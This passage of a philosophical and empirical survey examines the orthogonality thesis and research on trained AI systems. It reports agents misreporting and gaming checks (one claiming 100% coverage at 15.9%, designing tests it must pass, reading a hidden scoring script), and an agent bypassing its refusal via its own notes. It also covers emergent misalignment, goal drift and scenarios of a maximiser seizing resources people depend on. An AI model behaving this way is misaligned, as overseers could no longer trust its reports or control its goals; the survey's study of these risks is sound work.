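The result holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met, but Wentworth and Lorell note that such variables don't always exist. The guarantee also covers only observations that both models predict in the same way. It doesn't determine whether patches of static charge are paperclips if the old model made no predictions about them. Some goals are therefore easier to carry into a new theory than others, which is a problem for strong orthogonality if the difference is large.

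### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis as an alternative to the orthogonality thesis. The name extends Bostrom's geometric metaphor. If intelligence and goals were "diagonal" instead of orthogonal, all agents would converge on the same goals as they became more intelligent. Taylor rejects both views because she thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She denies that agents generally consist of two parts, beliefs that converge on the truth and values that stay fixed. She guesses that the angle is about three degrees from the diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

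One of her arguments is about the limits on real reasoners:

1. In a complicated world, it takes a great deal of computing to have beliefs and preferences as consistent as decision theory requires.
2. Agents with little intelligence will therefore tend to be inconsistent, while highly intelligent agents will tend to be nearly consistent, partly because others could exploit them if they were not.
3. Some combinations of intelligence and values are therefore harder to have than others, so strong orthogonality is false.

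Suppose an agent prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to paperclips. A trader could lead it round this circle indefinitely, charging a small fee for each exchange. A more intelligent agent would notice and drop one of the three preferences, but intelligence alone doesn't determine which. So intelligence affects how well an agent's preferences fit together, but the example gives little reason to expect intelligence to favour either paperclips or staples. In his exchange with Geraschenko, Yudkowsky similarly said that the arguments that depend on orthogonality still work if the thesis excludes circular preferences.

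Taylor's second argument uses logical induction, a theory of reasoning about mathematics that she helped to develop. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about an unfinished calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays a dollar if true, and the reasoner's probabilities as share prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

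*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, states that each probability eventually settles down. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability settles somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Taylor argues from this as follows:

1. Logical inductors are a good model of how a limited reasoner improves by thinking.
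2. If such a reasoner can't fully calculate its own utility function, its judgement of how good each outcome is will change as it thinks.
3. On questions that no proof can settle, thinking doesn't lead all such reasoners to the same answer.
4. What they value therefore changes with intelligence, but does not converge.

Suppose an agent's utility function gives outcome A a value of 10 if a certain digit of pi is 7 and 0 otherwise, while outcome B is always worth 2. Before calculating the digit, the agent expects A to be worth 1 and prefers B. If it finds that the digit is 7, it prefers A. Its preference has changed, but most people would say that it has only learned what its fixed goal requires. Taylor's argument is stronger for statements that no proof can settle, because the agent's estimate then has no correct answer to approach, and its leanings work more like values. However, few goals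 seem to depend on such statements, and a goal about the number of paperclips in a factory doesn't. The model also differs from any actual agent, since Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and point out that it doesn't make decisions.

The third argument is about ontological change:

1. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies.
2. The most natural way to state a utility function is in terms of an ontology.
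3. An agent's intelligence therefore affects its utility function through its ontology, which contradicts strong orthogonality.

Taylor adds that nobody has a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new ontology. Ideally, a new theory would agree with the old one and only add detail, but physics has not developed that way, so any translation has to distort something. She also thinks paperclips are most natural as a goal for agents of roughly human intelligence, and less natural for agents that understand physics better. She says a satisfactory method of translation would change her mind about this argument.

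Taylor is more cautious about weak orthogonality. She thinks it may be false for values that are incompatible with any realistic ontology, and that very inconsistent preferences may limit how intelligent an agent can be. But she says something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent, and uses this as evidence against the diagonal view. Her thesis is mainly about which combinations of intelligence and values are natural or likely.

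### Gillis on science and value drift

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that to improve itself very rapidly, an AI would have to do pioneering science, such as working out how proteins fold or human minds work, and that this would repeatedly upset its picture of the world. People survive such upsets remarkably well, and he thinks this is because they don't have a single fixed utility function. Different parts of a person's mind consider a new idea in different moods and from different perspectives, some of them borrowed from other people. Some perspectives work better than others, and they later merge. This process makes people good at radical inquiry, but it also lets their values drift.

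Gillis argues that if only minds like this can get through ontological crises, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to value drift. He thinks an AI rigid enough to keep wanting paperclips could not do the inquiry it needed to model people correctly or exploit unexpected discoveries, and people would probably notice its growth in time to destroy it. His argument is about what a mind needs to do science, while *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues from competition. Gillis concedes that his conclusion offers little comfort, since a paperclip maximiser might first drift to some other alien goal and then destroy everything.

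Most of the argument depends on the condition that no other kind of mind would work. Gillis supports it with a speculative account of how human brains merge perspectives. Even if that account is right, it doesn't rule out other solutions. One of his examples has become less persuasive, because specialised programs now predict how proteins fold without revising any goals. But these programs work within existing chemistry, so he could reply that this isn't the kind of science he meant.

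### From translating a goal to changing it

Gillis must show both that a scientific mind has to translate its goal and that it has to let the goal change. Translation does change a goal in one sense, because it settles cases the old goal left open, such as whether the maximiser should count patches of static charge as paperclips. But the translations by shape and by function agree about ordinary paperclips, and neither makes human happiness part of the goal. An agent could settle the open cases and still reject any goal that disagreed with its old one about clear cases. The value drift Gillis describes could change its view of the clear cases too.

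The maximiser can also study quantum fields before it chooses a translation, and it has reason to, because understanding physics will help it make more paperclips by either count. It might adopt a bad translation afterwards, but it could reduce that risk by adopting a rule for translating before it starts studying.

*Ontology identification* suggests what such a rule might look like. The diamond-making AI could search its model for things that bond to four others of the same kind in the right pattern, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It would repeat the search whenever the model changed and ask its programmers if it found several candidates. The article calls this an open problem, and even asking for help could go wrong, since "programmer" is another concept the AI would have to find in its new model. If the rule worked, the AI could keep the same goal through many changes of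 theory. But the rule has to exist before the discovery and exclude some possible translations. Otherwise, defenders of the thesis could say after every discovery that the result was what the rule meant all along, and nothing would count as a change of goal.

*Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, proposes a simpler rule. If something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value that instead. For example, someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The rule is harder to apply if they also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, which turns out to be something different. If they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, they don't need to start valuing whatever fluid most resembles it. They can go back to the feeling of warmth that caloric was supposed to explain. The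 article acknowledges that someone who stopped valuing warmth altogether could be just as consistent. An agent that becomes more intelligent can therefore keep its goal through a crisis, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

People usually keep their goals when their concepts change. Those who learn that a table is mostly empty space still buy tables, and few students change their taste in music after a course in quantum mechanics. This is partly because people keep using their old concepts alongside the new ones. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and *ontology identification* expects a realistic AI to need several levels of description too. Some discoveries have larger effects. A person who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants may have to rebuild their whole morality if they stop believing in God, because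 the new view removes what their values referred to, whereas physics only explains what a table is made of. Paperclips are more like tables in this respect. But no person has gone through as large an increase in intelligence as Taylor and Gillis have in mind, so the human record is limited evidence about a superintelligence.

Defenders of strong orthogonality can also reply that it already allows for these difficulties, because it claims only that an agent is as tractable as its goal. If it is hard to say what a paperclip is in terms of quantum fields, the goal itself is hard. This is a good reply where the difficulty lies in finding or making paperclips. But the strong form, as Arbital states it, also implies that keeping a goal involves no special difficulty, and translating a goal into new concepts seems to involve both kinds of difficulty. People whom aliens paid for each paperclip could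 ask the aliens whether tiny clips counted, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the question itself, unless it had designers to consult and a reason to accept their answer. If this took little effort compared with everything else a superintelligence does, a paperclip maximiser might still meet the standard of 95% efficiency that Yudkowsky suggested to Christiano.

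## Whether competition favours agents that value intelligence

A paperclip maximiser that thinks 95% as efficiently as its rivals would still be highly intelligent, but it might not survive a long competition with them. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis build on this point. They accept that an agent with almost any goal could exist, but argue that those that survive competition and keep improving themselves will tend to value intelligence for its own sake.

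### Land's will to think

The philosopher Nick Land made an early version of this argument on his blog. He starts from Omohundro's convergent goals, such as self-preservation and getting resources, which most theorists regard as means to other goals. In a passage Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that these convergent goals "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating things that began as means. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people's ancestors survive, and people now enjoy sugar even when it harms them. Land thinks the most important convergent goal is intelligence itself, because an agent that keeps improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves some outside goal.

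Pollack finds it plausible that even love and justice began as aids to survival. But if Land is right about this, many different final goals began as means, and a paperclip maximiser could arise in the same way. Its owners would want paperclips only as a means to profit, but training could make paperclips the machine's final goal.

Land also argues that nothing can become intelligent without a drive to think, which he calls the "will to think". He changes the story of Gandhi and the pill so that the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could not predict before taking it. Land believes that refusing this pill is self-defeating, because anyone who argues for refusing it has to rely on thinking. He also argues that those who refuse will probably lose to those who don't.

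But an agent can rely on thought without wanting more of it whatever the risk. Suppose the pill would let a paperclip maximiser make ten times as many paperclips if it kept its goal, and none if it didn't. Taking the pill would double its expected output if it had a 20% chance of keeping the goal, but halve it if the chance were 5%. The maximiser could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, an option that Land's story leaves out. His stronger point is that an agent that turned down every risky improvement might fall behind a competitor that accepted them all.

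### What a narrow goal costs

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) develops this point into an argument about natural selection among AI systems. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that no argument could persuade every possible mind, and that a crude system with money and access to automated laboratories could do enormous damage. It denies only that a reflective, self-improving agent is likely to stay bound to a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training.

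According to the essay, a goal such as making paperclips uses up computing power. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent whenever its picture of the world changes, and go on wanting paperclips after learning that this desire was an accident of its training. It must also reject changes that would make its motives more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly. Those rivals could spend the same computing power on growth.

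Some of these disadvantages look doubtful. An agent that judges everything by the number of paperclips needs no effort to ignore where its goal came from, because the goal's origin doesn't affect that number. Translating the goal into new concepts does take work, but an agent that values intelligence has to do this too. It must decide whether a faster mind counts as more intelligent than a deeper one, or whether a thousand copies of a mind count for more than one. If it wants to go on valuing intelligence, it also has to reject changes that would make it value something else.

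The essay's evidence from human history is more persuasive. Human drives evolved for finding food and winning mates, yet people have built rockets and particle colliders, and some have ruined their lives over chess. The essay concludes that goals broaden as intelligence grows. This may well be true of vague drives such as curiosity or a wish for status, which many activities can satisfy. Human history is weaker evidence that precise goals broaden, since people still like sugar despite their scientific progress.

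### What generality costs

A different argument about computing power supports the opposite conclusion. *orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from having an AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. It argues that being able to switch takes extra computing power, because the AI must keep information that is useless for its present goal but might matter for another one.

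Suppose a warehouse robot plans each move by simulating 1,000 routes, using one unit of computing per route. Its makers could instead use a million units to train it to choose moves directly, at one unit per move. Training would use less computing in total after just over 1,000 moves. But if the task changed every 100 moves and the robot needed retraining each time, planning would use only about a tenth as much computing as training. Many AI systems are specialised because training saves computing when the task stays the same for long enough, and some learn nothing about the world except what helps them get their particular reward.

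This is a good reason not to expect every AI to be able to switch goals, but it doesn't suggest that competition favours agents that value intelligence, since the savings go to systems that specialise. *orthogonality is expensive* leaves open whether the future will contain one fully general system, several, or many narrow ones. An agent that improves itself without limit probably needs more general knowledge than a warehouse robot, but it could have that knowledge and still pursue only one goal.

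### Goals ascribed from outside and goals represented inside

Another argument from selection depends on a distinction between two senses of having a goal. An observer can ascribe a goal to anything that reliably preserves or spreads its form, even a growing ice crystal. An agent can also represent a goal in its own model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons seems to have the goal of avoiding extreme heat and cold, but it cannot want a job, because it has no concept of a job.

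Some critics conclude that the thesis fails for represented goals, since an agent's model of the world limits what it can want. They add that selection shapes goals and models together. Animals, for example, have appetites and enough understanding of their surroundings to satisfy them. This combination happened to spread their ancestors' genes, although animals don't generally aim to do that.

The worm is a poor counterexample because Bostrom's caveats already cover minds too simple to hold complex goals, and even strong orthogonality arguably allows for a goal's complexity. The critics reply that a superintelligence would also be smaller than the world it models, so some concepts would never fit in its mind. This would rule out a goal that depended on the exact position of every particle in the universe, but not the goal of making paperclips.

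The more useful idea of joint selection implies that an agent's likely goals depend on the environment that shaped it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If agents evolved in a world that consisted only of repeated rounds of this game, selection might well favour those that valued cooperation, but another world would favour something else. This dependence gives developers some hope of predicting which goals their training will produce, but also a reason to doubt that every environment favours the same goal.

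### Wanting intelligence as a means

Competition can select agents only by what they do. A rival watching a paperclip maximiser build more computers could not distinguish it from an agent that values intelligence for its own sake. Both would turn nearby matter into computing hardware, collect as much of the sun's energy as they could, and send probes to other stars. They might behave almost identically for millions of years, until growth slowed and the maximiser began to turn its hardware into paperclips.

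*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Arbital's point that an agent can pursue knowledge without valuing it for its own sake. But it argues that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up when it reflects on them and meets things it could not have foreseen.

Surprises could favour curious agents if planners regularly underestimated the value of exploration. Suppose an experiment uses one unit of resources and has a 1% chance of a discovery worth 150 units. The experiment returns 1.5 units on average, so a maximiser that knows the odds will run it. A maximiser that puts the chance at 0.5% will not, but a curious agent will run it anyway. If the discovery is worth only 50 units, the curious agent loses half a unit on average. Valuing intelligence for its own sake therefore helps agents that would otherwise explore too little but handicaps those that already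 explore the right amount.

Valuing intelligence could also come to dominate within a single agent. The part that counts paperclips might stay simple while the parts that learn and plan became far more capable. Those parts could develop drives of their own and learn to bypass the paperclip counter. An agent that foresaw this would try to prevent it, but a badly designed one might not notice in time.

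### How long the competition lasts

Suppose a paperclip maximiser's goal does slow its growth slightly. Each time a rival doubles its resources, the maximiser's resources grow to 1.98 times their previous level, 1% less than double. After *n* doublings, the ratio of the maximiser's resources to the rival's is 0.99ⁿ times what it was at the start. The last column of the table is for a maximiser that starts ten doublings ahead, with 1,024 times the rival's resources.

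| Doublings by the rival | Maximiser's relative size after an equal start | Maximiser's relative size after a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 926 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 375 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |

If the two agents start equal, the maximiser falls to half its rival's size after about 69 doublings and eventually becomes insignificant. With the head start, it stays ahead for almost 690 doublings, but growth can't continue for that long. An agent that began with one kilogram of matter would need all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms, after about 176 doublings. At that point, even a maximiser without a head start would be about 17% as large as its rival. A small handicap could decide the outcome only if the agents kept competing for resources that one of them already held.

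The maximiser's disadvantage may not recur in this way either. If working out what counts as a paperclip took a fixed amount of computing at each step, it would use 1% of the agent's resources, then 0.5%, then 0.25% as those resources doubled, and the maximiser would never be more than about 2% behind. A maximiser that kept devoting 1% of its resources to paperclips would lose the full 1% at every step. But a patient one could wait until it had no rivals, so competition gives an agent a clearer reason to be patient than to value intelligence as an end.

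An agent with a narrow goal might gain enough power to disable every competitor early on, before a handicap that would have mattered after 500 doublings could take effect. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its argument. It replies that the winner would have to keep thinking to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. That seems right, but these tasks only give the winner a reason to want intelligence as a means.

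A better reply is that competition could resume among the parts of the winner. The British Empire had few equals at its height, but it weakened and broke up, and its former parts went on competing. An AI that spread across many stars might also struggle to keep distant copies of itself in agreement. Unlike an empire, it might be able to give every copy exactly the same goal and check the copies for changes. How long its rule lasted would depend on how well it preserved that goal.

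The essay names five observations that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general search for more options.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
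- One agent locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

These commitments make the view easier to test, although one sympathetic commenter had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. A system that sought ever more computing power would seem to confirm the essay's prediction even if it wanted that power only to make paperclips. To tell whether it valued intelligence for its own sake, an observer would need to see what it did when more intelligence no longer helped it make paperclips.

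### What the winners would be like

Selection doesn't always reward intelligence. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that ants do extremely well because they fit their environments closely. Simple AI agents might do even better, because they could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

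This reply works less well against simple machines that spread through space and consume whatever energy they find. Thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any thinking that uses more than it gains. On Earth, the most intelligent species has gained control of a great deal of energy, which suggests that intelligence has so far gained much more energy than it has used. That may continue while there are new sources of energy to discover. Once there are none, the most successful agents might be only as intelligent as they need to be to keep the energy they have.

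Even if the winners valued intelligence above everything else, they might not be kind to people. The essay states that "no love for humans follows" from its argument. Such an agent could build more computers with the matter and energy that people depend on, much as a paperclip maximiser would use them to make paperclips. Pollack reports that Land is content to see purely human concerns, which Land calls "monkey business", abandoned. Pollack sides with humans.

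The essay adds that a universe without people at its centre might still contain understanding and beauty, and so need not be worthless. This is a judgement about what is good, and an agent's success in competition is no evidence for it, because machines that did nothing except spread might also succeed.

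## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can retrain a language model and check whether its abilities and conduct change together, although nobody has observed superintelligent agents competing. Researchers have run many such tests since 2025, often by training a model to behave badly in one way and then testing it on something else.

### One bad habit that spreads

In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that after 6,000 such examples the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other things. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned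 answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

It looks like just what the orthogonality thesis would predict, the same ability with different values, but only if the ability really stays the same. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked this. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and tested them before and after on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They left out any item on the same subject as the training. Their score is the rise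 in bad behaviour as a share of the rise that was still possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 50% of its answers before the training and 75% afterwards would score 0.5. Capability is the average result on science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tests.

| Model | Average rise in bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
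|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Domingues and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B and three other models behaved considerably worse after fine-tuning, while their capability hardly changed. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, scored near zero for bad behaviour. But in six of the eight models, the share of coherent answers also fell by more than ten percentage points, and the behaviour scores ignore incoherent answers. The finding that capability hardly changed rests on three short tests, none of which measures whether a model could still do research or improve a program.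 The last model may have been unaffected because the fine-tuning reached its attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

### Traits that move together

Training a model to give bad answers in one field can also make it give bad answers in others, which suggests that developers cannot adjust each value separately. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured how often they gave such answers in other fields. After a standard statistical transformation, the rates in the trained field and in the other fields fell near a straight line, which was much the same for different models. For sycophancy the two rates were roughly equal, so a model that flattered people in 80% of its legal answers would do so in about 80% of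 its financial ones.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the bad habit spread less only when the model learned it less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues weakened this link for unsafe advice, though not for sycophancy, by training only the last three layers of a model. The line from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice had a slope of 0.37 in that case, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers.

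Nadaf offers an explanation based on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model already had a small set of internal directions that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised such answers to as much as 45.4%. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four models to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning makes a model act like a character it has already learned from such text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning weakens the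 effects of the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since a model might act like the villain once the effects of its training as an assistant weaken.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course in his own small fine-tunes, where the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. These findings are good reasons to distrust exact rates and simple explanations based on intention, but if anything, a model's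 conduct still seems too easy to change.

Emergent misalignment therefore shows that a model's conduct can change a great deal while its test scores stay the same, and that a model that acquires one bad trait tends to acquire others. These traits are less closely linked than a single score implies. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates of misalignment, Domingues and colleagues found that 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Critics of the thesis need to show that values are linked to intelligence, and a link between one value and another does not show that. Links between values matter more to developers, who may find that a model trained on human writing takes on familiar combinations of traits much more readily than strange ones.

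### Whether preferences become more coherent with scale

An agent's goals can be independent of its intelligence only if it has goals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'.

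Those models only stated their preferences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). However, some models tended to pick an option because of its position on the page, which can create cycles by itself. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 and the rank correlation was only −0.43, which could be due to chance. For workplace tasks, little of the trend remained after a similar correction.

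Greater coherence is to be expected from Taylor's argument about inconsistent preferences, but it doesn't determine what the models prefer. Wang and colleagues found some agreement in those preferences. Two models' rankings of ten types of question typically had a correlation of about 0.79, and all 20 models avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. Their rankings of industries agreed less, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. The models also used free time and tools differently. Claude Opus 4.6 made mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weak models shared the general pattern for questions, although we would expect them to be outliers if intelligence itself made preferences converge. Similar training data and methods seem a likelier cause of the agreement.

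The models shared an aversion to questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. More capable models were also more inclined to avoid tedious work, although many people use AI for such work. Wang and colleagues think developers did not deliberately train either preference.

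A model may rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to pursue them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utility functions to the stated choices of seven models, which predicted an average of 94.4% of further choices. But according to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they used the models' preferred outcomes to encourage better work. A paperclip maximiser would have to work harder to get paperclips as well as rank them first.

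### Holding a goal through a long task

Researchers usually study goal drift by giving an agent a goal in its instructions and checking whether it keeps pursuing that goal. *Technical Report* (2025) found that all the agents it evaluated tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. This happened partly because agents became more likely to copy patterns in their earlier behaviour as the record of it grew.

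Newer agents do better, but they can inherit drift from weaker ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in a simulated stock market with instructions to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. This could be a serious problem for an agent that improves itself, since it also inherits a record from a less capable predecessor. The theory of goal preservation deals with agents that judge a change by their present goal, whereas these agents apparently inferred their goal partly from the record they inherited.

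Better resistance to drift has a downside too, because an agent that can hold a good goal for weeks can also hold a bad one. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' unsteadiness currently limits some of the risks from deception.

### Agents that change themselves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts on a set of AI research tasks. It also found that leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

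Safety has generally declined when agents learned from their own output. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves, and every model became a little less safe with each step. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports similar declines when agents changed their memory, tools or working methods. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, went from completing 39.5% of unsafe tasks to 55.3%. This does not necessarily mean its aims became worse, because an agent that gets better at completing tasks in general will complete more of the unsafe ones unless it also becomes more cautious.

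Drawing on harmless experience can make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases where an agent refused a dangerous request until it consulted its notes on past successes. The notes described how to carry out ordinary actions, such as lighting something, and the agent then carried them out when it should have stopped. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that selection will make this worse, because safety training slightly weakens reasoning and a process that rewards only capability will discard the effects of that training. Small losses of safety could add up over many generations, as small risks to a goal do, so it would be sensible to score safety along with capability.

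Stated values have held up better. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and survived as many as 100 revisions. This is weaker evidence of goal preservation than it sounds, because Stroganov measured the content of the prompts and not the models' behavior. The trained networks also never changed, so they could have supplied the same values at every round.

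The models differed greatly in how well they judged their own changes. Two Claude models rejected about 70% of their drafts and always stopped on their own, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o rejected 3.6%, and one of its runs was still going after 101 rounds. It described one new version as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive". GPT-4o tried to improve and kept its stated values, but it couldn't distinguish improvements from rewordings.

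Two other experiments did produce gains. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model wrote five generations of edits to its own parameters and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 76.30% to 77.75%. The reported gains are in mathematics, so it is unclear what else the edits changed.

The other experiment varied values directly. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 rounds, with ten runs for each set of values on each of six tasks. The agent's instructions included a short statement of values based on a psychological theory of what people care about. The "openness" statement told it to prefer bold changes, and the "conservation" statement favoured the opposite. Across all tasks, agents given the openness statement did better than agents given no values, and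 agents given the conservation statement did worse. An openness run beat a conservation run in roughly 79% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Irrelevant text of similar length made no clear difference. A statement based on concern for others slightly lowered scores overall. This result doesn't support the idea that ethical concern makes an agent more capable, though reading such a statement is not the same as being concerned for others.

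This is the clearest experimental sign that an agent's power to improve something depends on its values. But all the agents were pursuing the same score, and the statements affected how they pursued it. Boldness here is a working habit that a paperclip maximiser could adopt as a means to its goal. It is less certain that it would, because it would have to recognise which habits are good. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values on one task, those that started with conservation improved, but those that started with openness got worse. The revised statements mostly became longer and more specific to the task, and neither group did as well as agents that kept the original openness statement.

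### Reporting success without achieving it

An agent that assesses its own work can fail in a similar way. Xie (2026), in *Forage V2*, studied agents that have to collect everything of a certain kind, such as every announcement in a government archive, without knowing how much there is. In an earlier version of the project, a single agent reported 100% coverage when it had found 15.9% of the items. If there had been 1,000 documents, it would have found 159 and declared the job finished. Xie distinguishes four kinds of agent self-deception:

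| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator blindness | Treats everything it found as everything there is | 100% reported at 15.9% actual coverage |
| Self-serving evaluation | Designs a test that it is bound to pass | It sets the total so that coverage can't fall below 100% |
| Quality as completeness | Stops when its work passes the test, although the test is too easy | Coverage fell from 100% to 88% after a stricter test, then recovered |
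| Knowledge contamination | Records a shortcut as a genuine lesson | One agent ran a hidden scoring script and saved what the script checked for as advice |

Self-serving evaluation resembles the delusion box because the agent controls the measure of its success. Denominator blindness requires only that a search end too soon, whether or not the agent wants to look successful. Contamination is the most worrying for self-improvement because later agents read the saved advice and built on it. Xie excluded those runs from the results.

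The remedy was to have one agent work out what a complete collection would contain and another collect the items, with neither able to see the other's code. With this arrangement in the earlier project, actual coverage reached 98.8% and the agents' reports were about right. Xie worked alone and ran each condition of the later study only six times, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the agents' reports became more accurate without anyone giving them a new final goal.

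### Existence, likelihood and stability

The fine-tuning experiments modestly support the claim that intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. They show that, at the level of ability tested, one model can be given quite different dispositions while its test scores stay similar. But nearly all of those dispositions are familiar from human writing, and none is as alien as the goal of making paperclips.

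The experiments provide more evidence about which agents are likely. The values that training produces do not seem random, because traits spread in predictable ways and different models share many preferences. Developers may be able to use this predictability, for instance by testing a model's advice on one subject to estimate the risk on another, though a predictable disposition can still be bad.

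The evidence on whether agents' values stay stable is mostly discouraging, since agents lost some of their caution as they learned, without anyone intending it. However, unlike the agents in the theory, they did not foresee the loss or try to prevent it.

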